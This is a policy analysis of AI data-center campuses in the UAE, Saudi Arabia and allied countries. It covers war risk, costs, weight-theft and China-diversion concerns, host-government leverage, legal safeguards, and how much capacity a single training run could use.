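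### Effects on cost, insurance, staffing and construction time

| | Documented by December 2026 | Expected or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No published figure | Stronger buildings, air defences and duplicate equipment |
| Insurance | No published premium | Expensive war cover, or a state guarantee |
| Staffing | Measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting | Higher pay and trouble recruiting foreign specialists |
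| Construction time | First 200 MW up to ten weeks later than a promise made in 2025 | Delays while new sites get land and grid connections |
| Investment | Some foreign investors waiting | Fewer American tenants, or smaller commitments |

On a rough estimate, stronger buildings seem affordable. If protection raised the $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and utility works by 25 to 50%, it would add $3 to 6 billion per gigawatt, or 8 to 16% of the full cost with chips. For the 4 GW after Stargate UAE, that would come to $12 to 24 billion. Underground construction and air defences could add much more, but the state might pay for the air defences out of its military budget.

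Insurance could be a lasting expense. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover. For a gigawatt campus worth $38 billion, each percentage point on the annual premium rate would add $380 million a year, about the cost of the gas needed to generate a gigawatt for a year. The Emirati state could bear the risk for G42's buildings. Chips and networks account for $26 billion of the total, so an American company that owned the chips would probably want insurance or a state guarantee.

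There is little evidence on staffing beyond the safety measures that Al Eqtisadiah reported. Construction continued through the war, so any loss of workers was not enough to stop it. Operations could be harder to staff than construction, because they need specialists who can easily find work in safer places.

The redesign's effect on construction time depends on what "first phase" means. If it means the first 1 GW, the original site would not reach that capacity until December 2029 at the central estimate's pace. G42 would have about three years to choose other sites and connect them to the grid, and the redesign might not delay the country's total capacity. If only the first 200 MW stays near Al Dhafra, G42 needs new sites immediately, and each six-month delay in adding capacity would lower the total at the end of 2030 by about 130 MW.

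The companies involved say demand has held up so far. Khazna said in a statement that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, according to a Bloomberg report that Al Eqtisadiah republished in September. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Khazna has an interest in sounding confident, but some independent evidence supports its view. MGX, the Emirati investment fund, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, after months of war, though it can spend that money outside the Gulf.

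An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors said in the Bloomberg report that the war had not deterred local investors, but that some international ones preferred to wait. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects American cloud companies to spread their data centers more widely as a hedge. He warned that without long-term commitments from those companies, Gulf projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers. This risk may matter more than physical damage, which G42 can repair, because G42 can't make American companies rent its buildings.

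### Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast

Oxagon, the industrial city where DataVolt is building, is much further from Iran than the Abu Dhabi campus is. The difference matters most for slow drones, because defenders would have hours to detect them and shoot them down before they reached Oxagon. The flight times below assume 180 km/h, about the speed of Iran's Shahed-136.

| Site | Approximate distance from Iran | Drone flight time |
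|---|---|---|
| UAE campus, near Al Dhafra | 250 km | 1.4 hours |
| Al-Saad, east of Riyadh | 550 km | 3 hours |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1,200 km | 6.7 hours |

Distance gives less protection against ballistic missiles, which can reach Oxagon from Iran in minutes. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, also threaten the Red Sea coast. Oxagon is about 1,400 km from northern Yemen, closer than the Israeli port of Eilat, which the Houthis have hit. They have also attacked ships in the Red Sea, but equipment from Europe could reach Oxagon through the Suez Canal without passing Yemen.

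There is no known attack on a Saudi data center, but the war has probably damaged other infrastructure in the kingdom. SecurityLab's *Облачные провайдеры стали военной целью* (2026) reported that satellites had recorded a fire at a Saudi oil facility and new damage in Bahrain.

American companies are still investing in Saudi Arabia, including in the east, which is closer to Iran and less safe than the west. Amazon said around the beginning of September that it would provide up to 50 MW in the planned AI Zone by 2028, according to Al Eqtisadiah. Microsoft confirmed that its new cloud region in the east would open in November 2026. Both projects are far smaller than a training campus, so they are weak evidence of whether an American company would put a gigawatt of chips there. Oxagon is the least exposed of the large Gulf projects, but only 100 MW is under construction there, and Humain's much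 bigger campus at Al-Saad is less than half as far from Iran.

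## Security and sovereignty objections to training outside the United States

An American company might be unwise to train its best model on a foreign campus, even if no missile ever hits the site. Critics fear that spies could steal the model, that Chinese companies could use the chips, and that the host government could exploit its control of the site in a dispute. They also expect foreign campuses to weaken America's lead in AI and its legal control over AI developers. These objections are strongest against training a leading model on a Gulf company's campus, weaker against serving ordinary users from the Gulf, and weakest against training in Norway, Canada or France.

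### Theft of model weights

The site that trains a model holds a full copy of its newest weights, which are all a thief needs. American authorities can do less to protect a site abroad, and the host country's agencies have easier access to it. Critics conclude that companies should train their best models in the United States. Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND told the newsletter Transformer in late 2024 that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, added that the United States would have less intelligence capability there to prevent or investigate a theft.

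Theft of a model's weights could wipe out years of technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, since many of them are part of the weights.

Anyone who gains access to a model's weights can easily copy them. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, while Epoch AI's hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights would take nearly a week. An operator can therefore slow a remote thief by limiting the site's outgoing traffic. But a campus near Al Dhafra should also keep backups elsewhere in case of an attack, and making each backup requires sending the whole model off the site.

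An engineer who maintains the training software may have access to saved copies of the model, and a technician could remove a drive or attach a device to a server. A state intelligence service could recruit or threaten either of them, or tamper with equipment before it arrives. In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, while level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states. In mid-2025 no company had reached even level 3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

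Training in the United States doesn't remove the risk of weight theft abroad if the developer then serves the same model from Abu Dhabi, because inference sites hold weights too. But a training site has the model months before its release, often before the developer has added all the safeguards. It also holds the training code and data, and engineers need deep access to fix failures during the run. Someone who secretly altered the data or code could change the model's behaviour in every copy made later. Inference's main weakness is that it puts copies in many places and exposes them to requests from the public.

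Some of a developer's most valuable knowledge would not have to move abroad. A later RAND report notes that algorithmic know-how is spread across code, documents and people, whereas a company can keep weights in one secure place. Researchers could stay in California and direct a run in Abu Dhabi remotely, although their code would still have to be on site.

The best reply to the security objection is that American sites are vulnerable too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and does not limit this warning to foreign sites. It also found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a competent thief would conceal the theft. A new foreign campus with strong protections could well be safer from remote hacking than an older American one.

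This reply doesn't address the risk from the host government, whose agents could enter the building or pressure its staff. Some chips can keep a model encrypted while they work on it, but *AI Security Priorities* describes this protection as insufficient for the most sensitive national security uses. A developer that doesn't trust the UAE has no technical fix it can fully rely on, though one that does has little reason to see Abu Dhabi as much riskier than Texas.

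### G42's links to China

Critics expect some of G42's computing power to serve China, because the company used to work closely with Chinese companies and can now buy large numbers of advanced chips. Chinese companies could rent those chips in Abu Dhabi instead of importing them. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, called the UAE "a back door for China" after the July 2026 rule gave G42 licence-free access.

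In the most serious allegation, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, which China used to increase the range of its air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye, the newspaper cited two sources for the transfer to Huawei. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) describes the technology as flight software, and Il Foglio names the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

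Outsiders can't judge the underlying intelligence. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Instead, in September 2024 it approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility within G42's data centers. Officials may have doubted the intelligence or thought Microsoft's control made the risk acceptable.

G42's use of Chinese equipment is better documented. In early 2024 a House of Representatives committee asked the Commerce Department to consider trade curbs on the company. G42 denied having links to China's government and military industry, Space War reported. It also said its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been "to fully align with our US partners", according to EnterpriseAM. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Huawei equipment in its data centers, which it removed only around the time of Microsoft's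 investment in 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out (Fortune, 2024).

G42 also gave up its Chinese investments, including about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that it moved these holdings to a new investment firm. If that firm is also Emirati, the transfer separates G42 from Chinese companies but does little to reduce the UAE's interest in them.

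Remote access is a bigger risk than smuggling. An H100 is small enough to smuggle, but a GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and inspectors would easily notice if one was missing. A Chinese customer could rent the same rack through a company registered elsewhere. According to Il Foglio, the rules don't prevent such rentals, although this may depend on whether BIS treats a cloud customer as an end user. Alibaba and ByteDance were reported to be training models in Southeast Asia in 2025, so keeping chips out of the Gulf would not stop remote access, but a campus of several gigawatts there could greatly expand it.

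### G42's compliance system

G42 has responded to these concerns with a set of controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says the controls were developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments and follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. G42 screens staff, restricts access, keeps logs and separates regulated computers from other systems.

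Semafor reported in 2025 that the servers in G42's data centers are physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so a hacker can't use those to get in. G42 doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centers. It also monitors how much computing customers use, which could reveal that one of them is training a very large model.

In February 2026 G42 announced the Assurance Compute Framework, which is meant to show continuously where each regulated chip is and whether its use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told Congress that the system would let policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW. G42 also plans to track computing work cryptographically. It described much of the framework as something it intends to do, and it is unclear how much is working.

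The Senate Democrats object that G42 is in effect setting its own standard. That goes a little too far, since the monitoring follows American requirements, but their concern has merit because American officials would rely largely on data from G42's own machines. Monitoring can also show that a customer is running a large job without showing who is behind the customer. Unannounced inspections and independent identity checks would make the system much more convincing.

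### What a host government could do

A developer can't move a gigawatt campus or quickly replace it, and the host government controls its land and electricity and the local police. Critics therefore argue that the host could pressure both an American company that depends on the campus and the US government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosts could use this leverage in a diplomatic crisis. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compares the danger to America's long dependence on Gulf oil.

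Cutting the power would be the simplest form of pressure. In Abu Dhabi, one state company sells the electricity and another runs the grid. A training run could resume from its last saved copy, but the chips would lose value while they stood idle. Servers and networks for a gigawatt cost about $26 billion and last three to five years, so each day without power would waste $14 million to $24 million of their value.

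The host could also seize the equipment. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that a Gulf state would do this if it decided that AI had become too important to leave to foreign companies. Less drastically, the host could issue a legal order to hand over data or give officials access to the computers.

The host also depends on the United States, which is the best reply to the objection that it could seize a campus or cut off access to computing. The UAE needs American chips, software and military support, and it has invested heavily in the American economy. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that computing has several chokepoints, including chips and software as well as energy and data centers, so a host can't impose an embargo as easily as an oil producer can. A government that seized a campus would also lose access to new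 chips.

Leverage depends on how much capacity is in the Gulf. In the central estimate, the UAE campus has 1.3 GW at the end of 2030. The four largest American campuses already had about 3.8 GW of IT load between them in November 2026. Losing the UAE campus would hurt its tenants but not stop American AI development. The comparison with oil is realistic only if several leading developers do their largest training runs in the Gulf.

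### What contracts and legal agreements can prevent

A developer can reduce these risks before it sends any chips, but no single protection covers all of them.

| Protection | What it can do | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with arbitration abroad | Provide compensation and set rules on customers | Seizure by a government that accepts the cost |
| American operator | Control daily access, screen customers and stop work remotely | Power cuts or entry by the police |
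| Data-embassy agreement | Protect data from local searches and court orders | Power cuts, or a host that breaks the agreement |
| Encryption with keys held abroad | Keep stored weights from someone who seizes the drives | Loss of the chips |
| Threat to stop chip sales | Make a seized cluster less useful over time | Use of the seized chips for several years |

The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the best-known contract of this kind. CSET reports that the agreement requires G42 to follow American export law and run identity checks that exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. But the agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, and as of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement.

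In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer joint ventures with American companies or subsidiaries of them, because US officials can hold an American company responsible. They concede that even these companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are expected to control the computers while G42 owns the buildings. Humain plans to own and operate its Nvidia clusters in Saudi Arabia, which gives the United States much less control.

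A data embassy is a facility on one country's territory where another country's law protects the data. Estonia has used one in Luxembourg to back up government records since the late 2010s. Saudi Arabia published a draft law for data embassies in 2025, but it is unclear whether the law has been adopted. According to Just Security, commentators have proposed putting data in Gulf campuses under American jurisdiction. This could settle which court may order access to the model weights, but it would not stop a government willing to ignore the agreement. Protecting a commercial training campus would also go far beyond storing another state's records.

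### American law and models trained abroad

Pilz told Transformer that the United States has less influence over how people use computing power when more of it is abroad. The host can set its own safety and copyright rules and decide who may use the chips. Developers might choose a host because its rules are loose. This objection is only partly right, because some American rules apply to a company wherever it operates.

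California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The threshold applies wherever the training takes place, so OpenAI would have much the same duties after a run in Abu Dhabi as after one in Texas. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 MW at 253,000 H100 equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, these would do about 10^20 calculations a second and reach the threshold in 12 days. But the law would have little practical effect on a model that G42 trained for itself and never offered in the United States.

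The federal government has fewer tools. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for reports on certain foreign training runs, safety tests and large computing clusters, according to War on the Rocks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of model weights as well as chips, but the Commerce Department doesn't enforce it. The companies' September 2026 accord with Trump includes independent audits but is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is unclear whether the audits will cover foreign sites.

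*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that American companies report to the US government their very large training runs and any large foreign jobs in data centers they own. This would cover an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi but not one that G42 did for itself on its own cluster.

Rules for overseas campuses are harder to enforce than to write. American officials can demand documents from OpenAI, but they can't search a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent. A court could order OpenAI to stop a training run, which its staff could do from California. If G42 becomes an American company to keep its chip access, American courts will have more power over it, but the buildings will remain under Emirati law.

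Another problem, which CSET describes, is that an operator could add a few thousand chips and one building at a time until the campus was far larger than anything American officials had reviewed. The risk has probably grown since July, because G42 no longer needs approval for each purchase.

### The American lead in AI

One economic objection is that if developers are competing for every chip Nvidia can supply, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for an American site. McGuire argues that the July rule will worsen the chip shortage and slow American AI development. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that cheap Gulf energy and capital could pull the industry abroad, since each developer would feel pressure to follow its competitors. Companies that could build in the Gulf would also have less reason to push for faster permits at home.

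In 2025 an unnamed administration official suggested that the most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security. This now looks unlikely, since the UAE campus would probably be only about half the size of the largest American one even at the end of 2030. Under the original US-UAE plan, American companies were due to receive about four fifths of the chips, and a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would still belong to an American company.

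The chip shortage matters less when American sites lack power. At Meta's Hyperion campus, for instance, finished buildings don't have electricity yet, so chips delivered there would sit idle. But sending a chip to Abu Dhabi slows American development if another American site has power ready for it.

As a rough test, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested in May 2025 that a single Gulf company with more than a million H100 equivalents by 2027 could have enough for the world's largest training cluster. With GB300s, that would take 400,000 GPUs and about 880 MW of IT load. Colossus 2 already has more power than that, so their figure is out of date. Their underlying point still holds, because the risk depends on the gap between Gulf and American sites as well as the number of chips sold.

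### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters argue that the United States gains more influence by building in the Gulf than by staying away. The Middle East Institute (2026) expects Gulf data centers with American chips, cloud services and security rules to spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. The institute has received large donations from the UAE, but the argument is plausible. G42's removal of Huawei equipment shows that access to American technology can change a Gulf company's behaviour.

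Gulf states also have capital, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the deals as a way to direct more of it toward American AI. CSET warns that this investment could also give Gulf states influence over American companies, if those companies adapt their policies to please Emirati or Saudi investors.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that China will quickly fill the gap if Washington turns the Gulf away. This is not yet a serious threat for large training campuses, because China doesn't have enough chips for its own developers. Matching the 100,000 GB300s planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take more than half of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. China could more credibly supply smaller inference clusters and AI models, which Chinese companies often release for free. The threat will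 grow if China learns to make many more chips.

Most of these benefits don't require very large training runs in the Gulf. American companies could build alliances, attract investment and compete with China by selling computing power for inference and smaller models. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends exporting this kind of capacity while keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest a similar limit that would give Emirati companies enough chips to train models one generation behind the best.

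American sites may not have enough power for the largest runs, which is the strongest argument for doing them in the Gulf. But the UAE campus is unlikely to offer more power at one site than the largest American campus before 2031. Until it does, a developer would take on the extra security risk without getting a larger training run.

### Norway, Canada and France

All three countries are American allies with independent courts, which makes theft by the host, seizure of equipment and secret deals with China much less likely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy name Norway, Canada, Finland and Australia as more reliable places than the Gulf to find energy for AI.

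Some objections remain even when the host is a close ally. Brookings notes that allies have their own intelligence laws and interests. French law, for instance, lets the intelligence services use surveillance to protect major economic and scientific interests. Ownership matters as well as location. The Emirati fund MGX is a partner in the French campus at Fouju, so a developer worried about Emirati access should ask who can enter that site and who controls its computers.

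Political leverage is also milder in these countries. A Norwegian government is very unlikely to seize a data center, but it could limit new grid connections. Quebec's energy minister already decides which large projects get electricity. These decisions could stop a campus from growing, but they are mostly public and companies can often challenge them in court.

A developer that trains in France would still have to comply with the European Union's AI Act if it has European customers, because the act applies to general-purpose models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trained them.

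Among the safer hosts, France may come close to matching the Gulf's power supply. The top of the estimate for one French site, 1.2 GW of facility power by the end of 2030, would support about 1 GW of IT load. The central estimate for the UAE is 1.3 GW. A developer looking abroad mainly for power would therefore lose little capacity by choosing France, if the French connections are ready on time. Norway and Canada are better suited to smaller training runs.

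### The hosts' dependence on the United States

Host countries worry that they will pay for a campus that Washington ultimately controls. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes many Gulf projects as dependent on continuing American approval. A local data center keeps data in the country but doesn't necessarily protect it from the laws of the operator's home country. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company like Microsoft to hand over data it stores abroad. Semafor reports that Emirati concerns about such laws helped motivate G42 to build its own secure systems.

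Europe has similar concerns. France's Bleu project offers Microsoft's cloud technology through a French company so customers can use it under local control. Egan notes that even close American allies have called for computing that doesn't depend on the United States. Hosts can use Chinese open models to reduce their dependence on American AI developers, but replacing these models later could be expensive, and hosts that run them on Nvidia chips still depend on American hardware.

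Measures that reassure American officials often reduce the host's control. Encryption that hides a model from Emirati spies also prevents Emirati regulators from inspecting it, and a data embassy requires the host to give up some legal authority over a site it may have paid for. Saudi Arabia is trying to keep more control by having Humain own and run the country's clusters, but Humain needs an American licence for every large purchase of chips.

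## How much of a campus could serve one training run

A single training run would get much less than a campus's headline power, because cooling takes part of it, tenants divide the rest, and each tenant needs some of its chips for other work. Even if G42 finished all 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus, the largest run there would probably have an IT load of 0.2 to 1.8 GW. No leading AI developer appears to have committed to training its largest model in the Gulf. Cheap electricity is a weak reason to do so, because electricity is only about 7% of a campus's yearly cost.

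### From headline power to one run

The power available to a single run depends on four numbers:

power for one run = energised facility power × share that reaches the computers × largest tenant's share × share of that tenant's chips used for the run

About 71% of the power reaches the computers if the site's peak PUE is 1.4, and 80% if it matches AWS's average of 1.25 in the UAE.

The tenant's share is harder to estimate. OpenAI may get all of Stargate UAE, or Oracle may keep half for its own cloud customers, so a reasonable range is 50 to 100%. A half share would resemble the plan at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, where Nebius would take 50 MW of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. For the full 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, 20 to 50% is more realistic, because G42 has discussed the other 4 GW with several companies. The low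 end of that range would be five tenants with 1 GW each.

The share of chips in one run changes from month to month. A tenant that mostly serves users and runs experiments might have 30% of its chips free for its largest run, while one that has cleared the site for a final run might use 90% and keep the rest as spares. A bigger site does not necessarily mean a bigger run, because developers use larger data centers to do more experiments and final runs as well as larger ones (Lee 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

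Of Stargate UAE's 1 GW, 720 MW could serve one training run in the high case (1,000 MW × 80% × 100% × 90%) and about 110 MW in the low case (1,000 MW × 71% × 50% × 30%).

| | First 200 MW | Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Whole campus, 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reaches the computers | 71–80% | 71–80% | 71–80% |
| Largest tenant's share | 50–100% | 50–100% | 20–50% |
| Share of its chips in one run | 30–90% | 30–90% | 30–90% |
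| Power for one run | 20–140 MW | 110–720 MW | 210–1,800 MW |
| With the midpoint of each range | 70 MW | 340 MW | 800 MW |

The ends of each range are unlikely, since the factors would all have to be low or all be high at once. The table assumes that each stage is fully energised, which is uncertain even for the two finished buildings. If the headline figures already refer to IT load, the high values rise by a quarter, to 2,250 MW for the whole campus.

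One training run could use about 10,000 to 65,000 GB300 GPUs in the first 200 MW. That is enough to train a capable model, but the IT load in the high case is only 12% of Colossus 2's in November 2026.

The likely American maximum of 2.5 GW by the end of 2030 is the IT load of a whole site, so a fair comparison must also allow for other work there. The largest American campuses mostly serve one developer each. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale data centers to open in 2026, each with a different operator. If one company had all 2.5 GW and put 30 to 90% of the site's chips into one run, the run would get 0.75 to 2.25 GW.

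One tenant would need 63 to 70% of a finished 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi to have as much power as the largest American developer. The central estimate is that the campus will have only 1.3 GW by the end of 2030. At that size, one training run could use 1.2 GW if a single tenant had the whole campus and put 90% of its chips on the run, or 0.2 GW if the tenant had half the campus and used 30% of its chips.

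### What companies plan to do with Gulf capacity

Most of the announced uses are inference. When OpenAI launched Stargate UAE, it promised to make ChatGPT available across the country and to bring its tools to government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. In November 2026 it signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

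The Emirati government could be a large customer. It wants AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to handle work in half of government sectors, services and operations by April 2028. Foreign demand is less certain. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said the UAE could reach about four billion people, but EconoTimes points out that G42's announcement names no overseas customers. If those customers don't appear, G42 might have spare chips to rent for training.

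OpenAI already has other places to train. It lists Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites among the supercomputers it uses for its most advanced models. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, an American developer owned by SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The 10 GW is announced capacity and may never be built in full, but it is ten times the size of Stargate UAE.

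The clearest plan for training in the Gulf is SpaceXAI's project with Humain. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that the first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300 GPUs to help train future versions of SpaceXAI's Grok model. The GPUs would need 40 MW of IT load, about 3% of Colossus 2's, so the cluster could support Grok's development but not its largest training run.

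Humain's other customers mainly want inference or rented computing. In 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Semafor that the company had sold all the capacity in its data centers, including those under construction. Humain and the American chipmaker Groq run an inference center in Saudi Arabia with users in more than 130 countries. According to EconoTimes, Humain presented its October 2026 expansion as a way to give businesses and developers more access to computing.

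Public statements are imperfect evidence, because AI developers rarely announce where they will train a model, and host governments like to hear about services for their citizens. The same GPUs can also switch from inference to training if the network between them is fast enough. OpenAI could therefore use Abu Dhabi for a large run without announcing it first, but it has little reason to while it has more capacity in the United States.

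### Training across several sites

If the UAE spreads the later phases over several locations, as Reuters' sources expect, a tenant could still combine them for one run. The sites would have to exchange data after each training step, and the time this takes depends on distance and bandwidth:

time per exchange = fibre length × 5 microseconds per km + data ÷ bandwidth

In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run, 23 sites share a 4,800 km network across the eastern United States. At 16 bits per weight, each exchange carries about 1.15 petabits, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send, plus 24 milliseconds of signal delay. The total of around 220 milliseconds is within the quarter-second limit for a five-second training step.

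Such a network would need about 120 pairs of fibres along the whole route. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

The UAE is much smaller. A loop of about 600 km could link Abu Dhabi, the northern emirates and the east coast, with a signal delay of 3 milliseconds. At Epoch AI's US prices, fibre and switches for nine sites would cost roughly $80 million, compared with more than $150 billion for 4 GW of data centers with chips. The cost of the network is therefore a smaller problem than getting the software to run efficiently over it.

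Meta has trained a model across several buildings at the largest scale reported so far. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. The buildings were probably around 10 km apart. If the GPUs used for Llama 4 were all H100s, their IT load would have been about 145 MW, roughly what one run could use in the first phase at Abu Dhabi.

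Meta keeps the GPUs that exchange data most often in the same part of a building. The traffic between buildings is mostly combined results from different copies of the model, which can be sent while the GPUs are still calculating. Only 11.3% of network traffic crosses between buildings, which matters because those links have only a third to an eighth of the bandwidth the GPUs could use.

The best arrangement depends on the model. When the links between sites were very narrow, Li and colleagues found that exchanging results between full copies of an ordinary model was 28% faster than dividing its layers between sites. But a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its many specialised parts for each piece of text, has more weights to exchange between copies, and with 128 experts, dividing the layers was 49% faster. A developer would therefore have to tune its software for each new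 layout of sites and type of model.

Distance also causes errors. Meta loses data packets between regions more than 20 times as often as within a building, and the chips may have to wait while the network resends the data. In Meta's simulations, a delay of 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to 200 km of fibre, slowed some training setups sharply.

Other companies have connected sites much further apart:

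| Company | Size of the run | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | More than 100,000 GPUs | Probably around 10 km | Used for Llama 4 |
| NVIDIA | 3,072 GPUs, 340 billion weights | 1,000 km | 96% of single-site speed |
| Google | 12 billion weights | Four US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | About 1,000 km | Wisconsin and Atlanta linked for joint training |

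NVIDIA reached 96% efficiency by combining the results within each data center and sending only the totals between them, in small pieces, while the chips did other work. The test used far fewer chips than a leading model would need, so it doesn't prove that the method would be as efficient with hundreds of thousands.

Google's method reduces communication much further. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its updates, and no site has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this cut the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second in a simulation with eight data centers. The resulting models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

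This method could suit the Gulf, because an attack or power cut at one site would not stop the others. In a simulation with many hardware failures, useful training continued 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a conventional run. But Google's 12-billion-weight model is thousands of times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example, and small losses in quality could grow in a model that large.

Microsoft may have done larger long-distance training runs than NVIDIA or Google, but it hasn't published their size. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles (193,000 km) of fibre, which lets sites in different states run one training job together. Microsoft says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Epoch AI expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before combining distant sites, but Microsoft and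 Meta have started combining sites while their campuses are still growing.

Multi-site training helps the United States at least as much as the UAE. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example are near existing gas plants, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. If a developer can combine several such sites, it has less need for a multi-gigawatt campus abroad.

A developer could also add a Gulf campus to an American run. Sending 1.15 petabits through a cable with MAREA's capacity of 200 terabits per second would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the training step. If the sites exchanged data only once every 100 steps, the transfers would add about 1% to the training time. The developer would need nearly all the capacity of a transatlantic cable. It would also have to keep a full copy of the model in the Gulf, so the security objections would still apply.

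Reinforcement learning is easier to split between distant sites. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. A Gulf campus could generate the attempts while an American campus updated the model, although the Gulf campus would need regular copies of the updated weights.

### Cheap power or early power

Electricity is a small part of what a campus costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center with 1 GW of IT load costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of its equipment and buildings spread over their useful lives. It assumes a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71%, which gives:

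1 GW × 1.14 × 71% × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Servers and networks account for about $6.2 billion, and buildings and utility works for $1.6 billion. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the total would rise to $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to less than 5%.

Rental prices lead to a similar figure. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the electricity for an H100 at about $1,000 a year, while renting one costs more than $15,000. Halving the price of electricity would reduce the cost of a campus by only 3 to 4%. A developer also may not get a discount in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

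Other costs in the Gulf could easily exceed the savings. The figures below are for 1 GW of IT load and use the war-related estimates given earlier.

| Change | Effect on yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity at half the American price | Saves $300 million |
| Installed chips and buildings idle for one month | Wastes $650 million |
| War insurance, for each percentage point of premium | Adds $380 million |
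| Buildings 25 to 50% more expensive because of protection | Adds $390 to 780 million |

One month of delay after the chips arrive would cost more than a year's electricity. Such a delay is plausible, since DW reports that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has already held up hardware deliveries. A shortage of specialists could also keep chips idle longer after a failure, and Epoch AI lists the UAE's small local workforce among the country's disadvantages.

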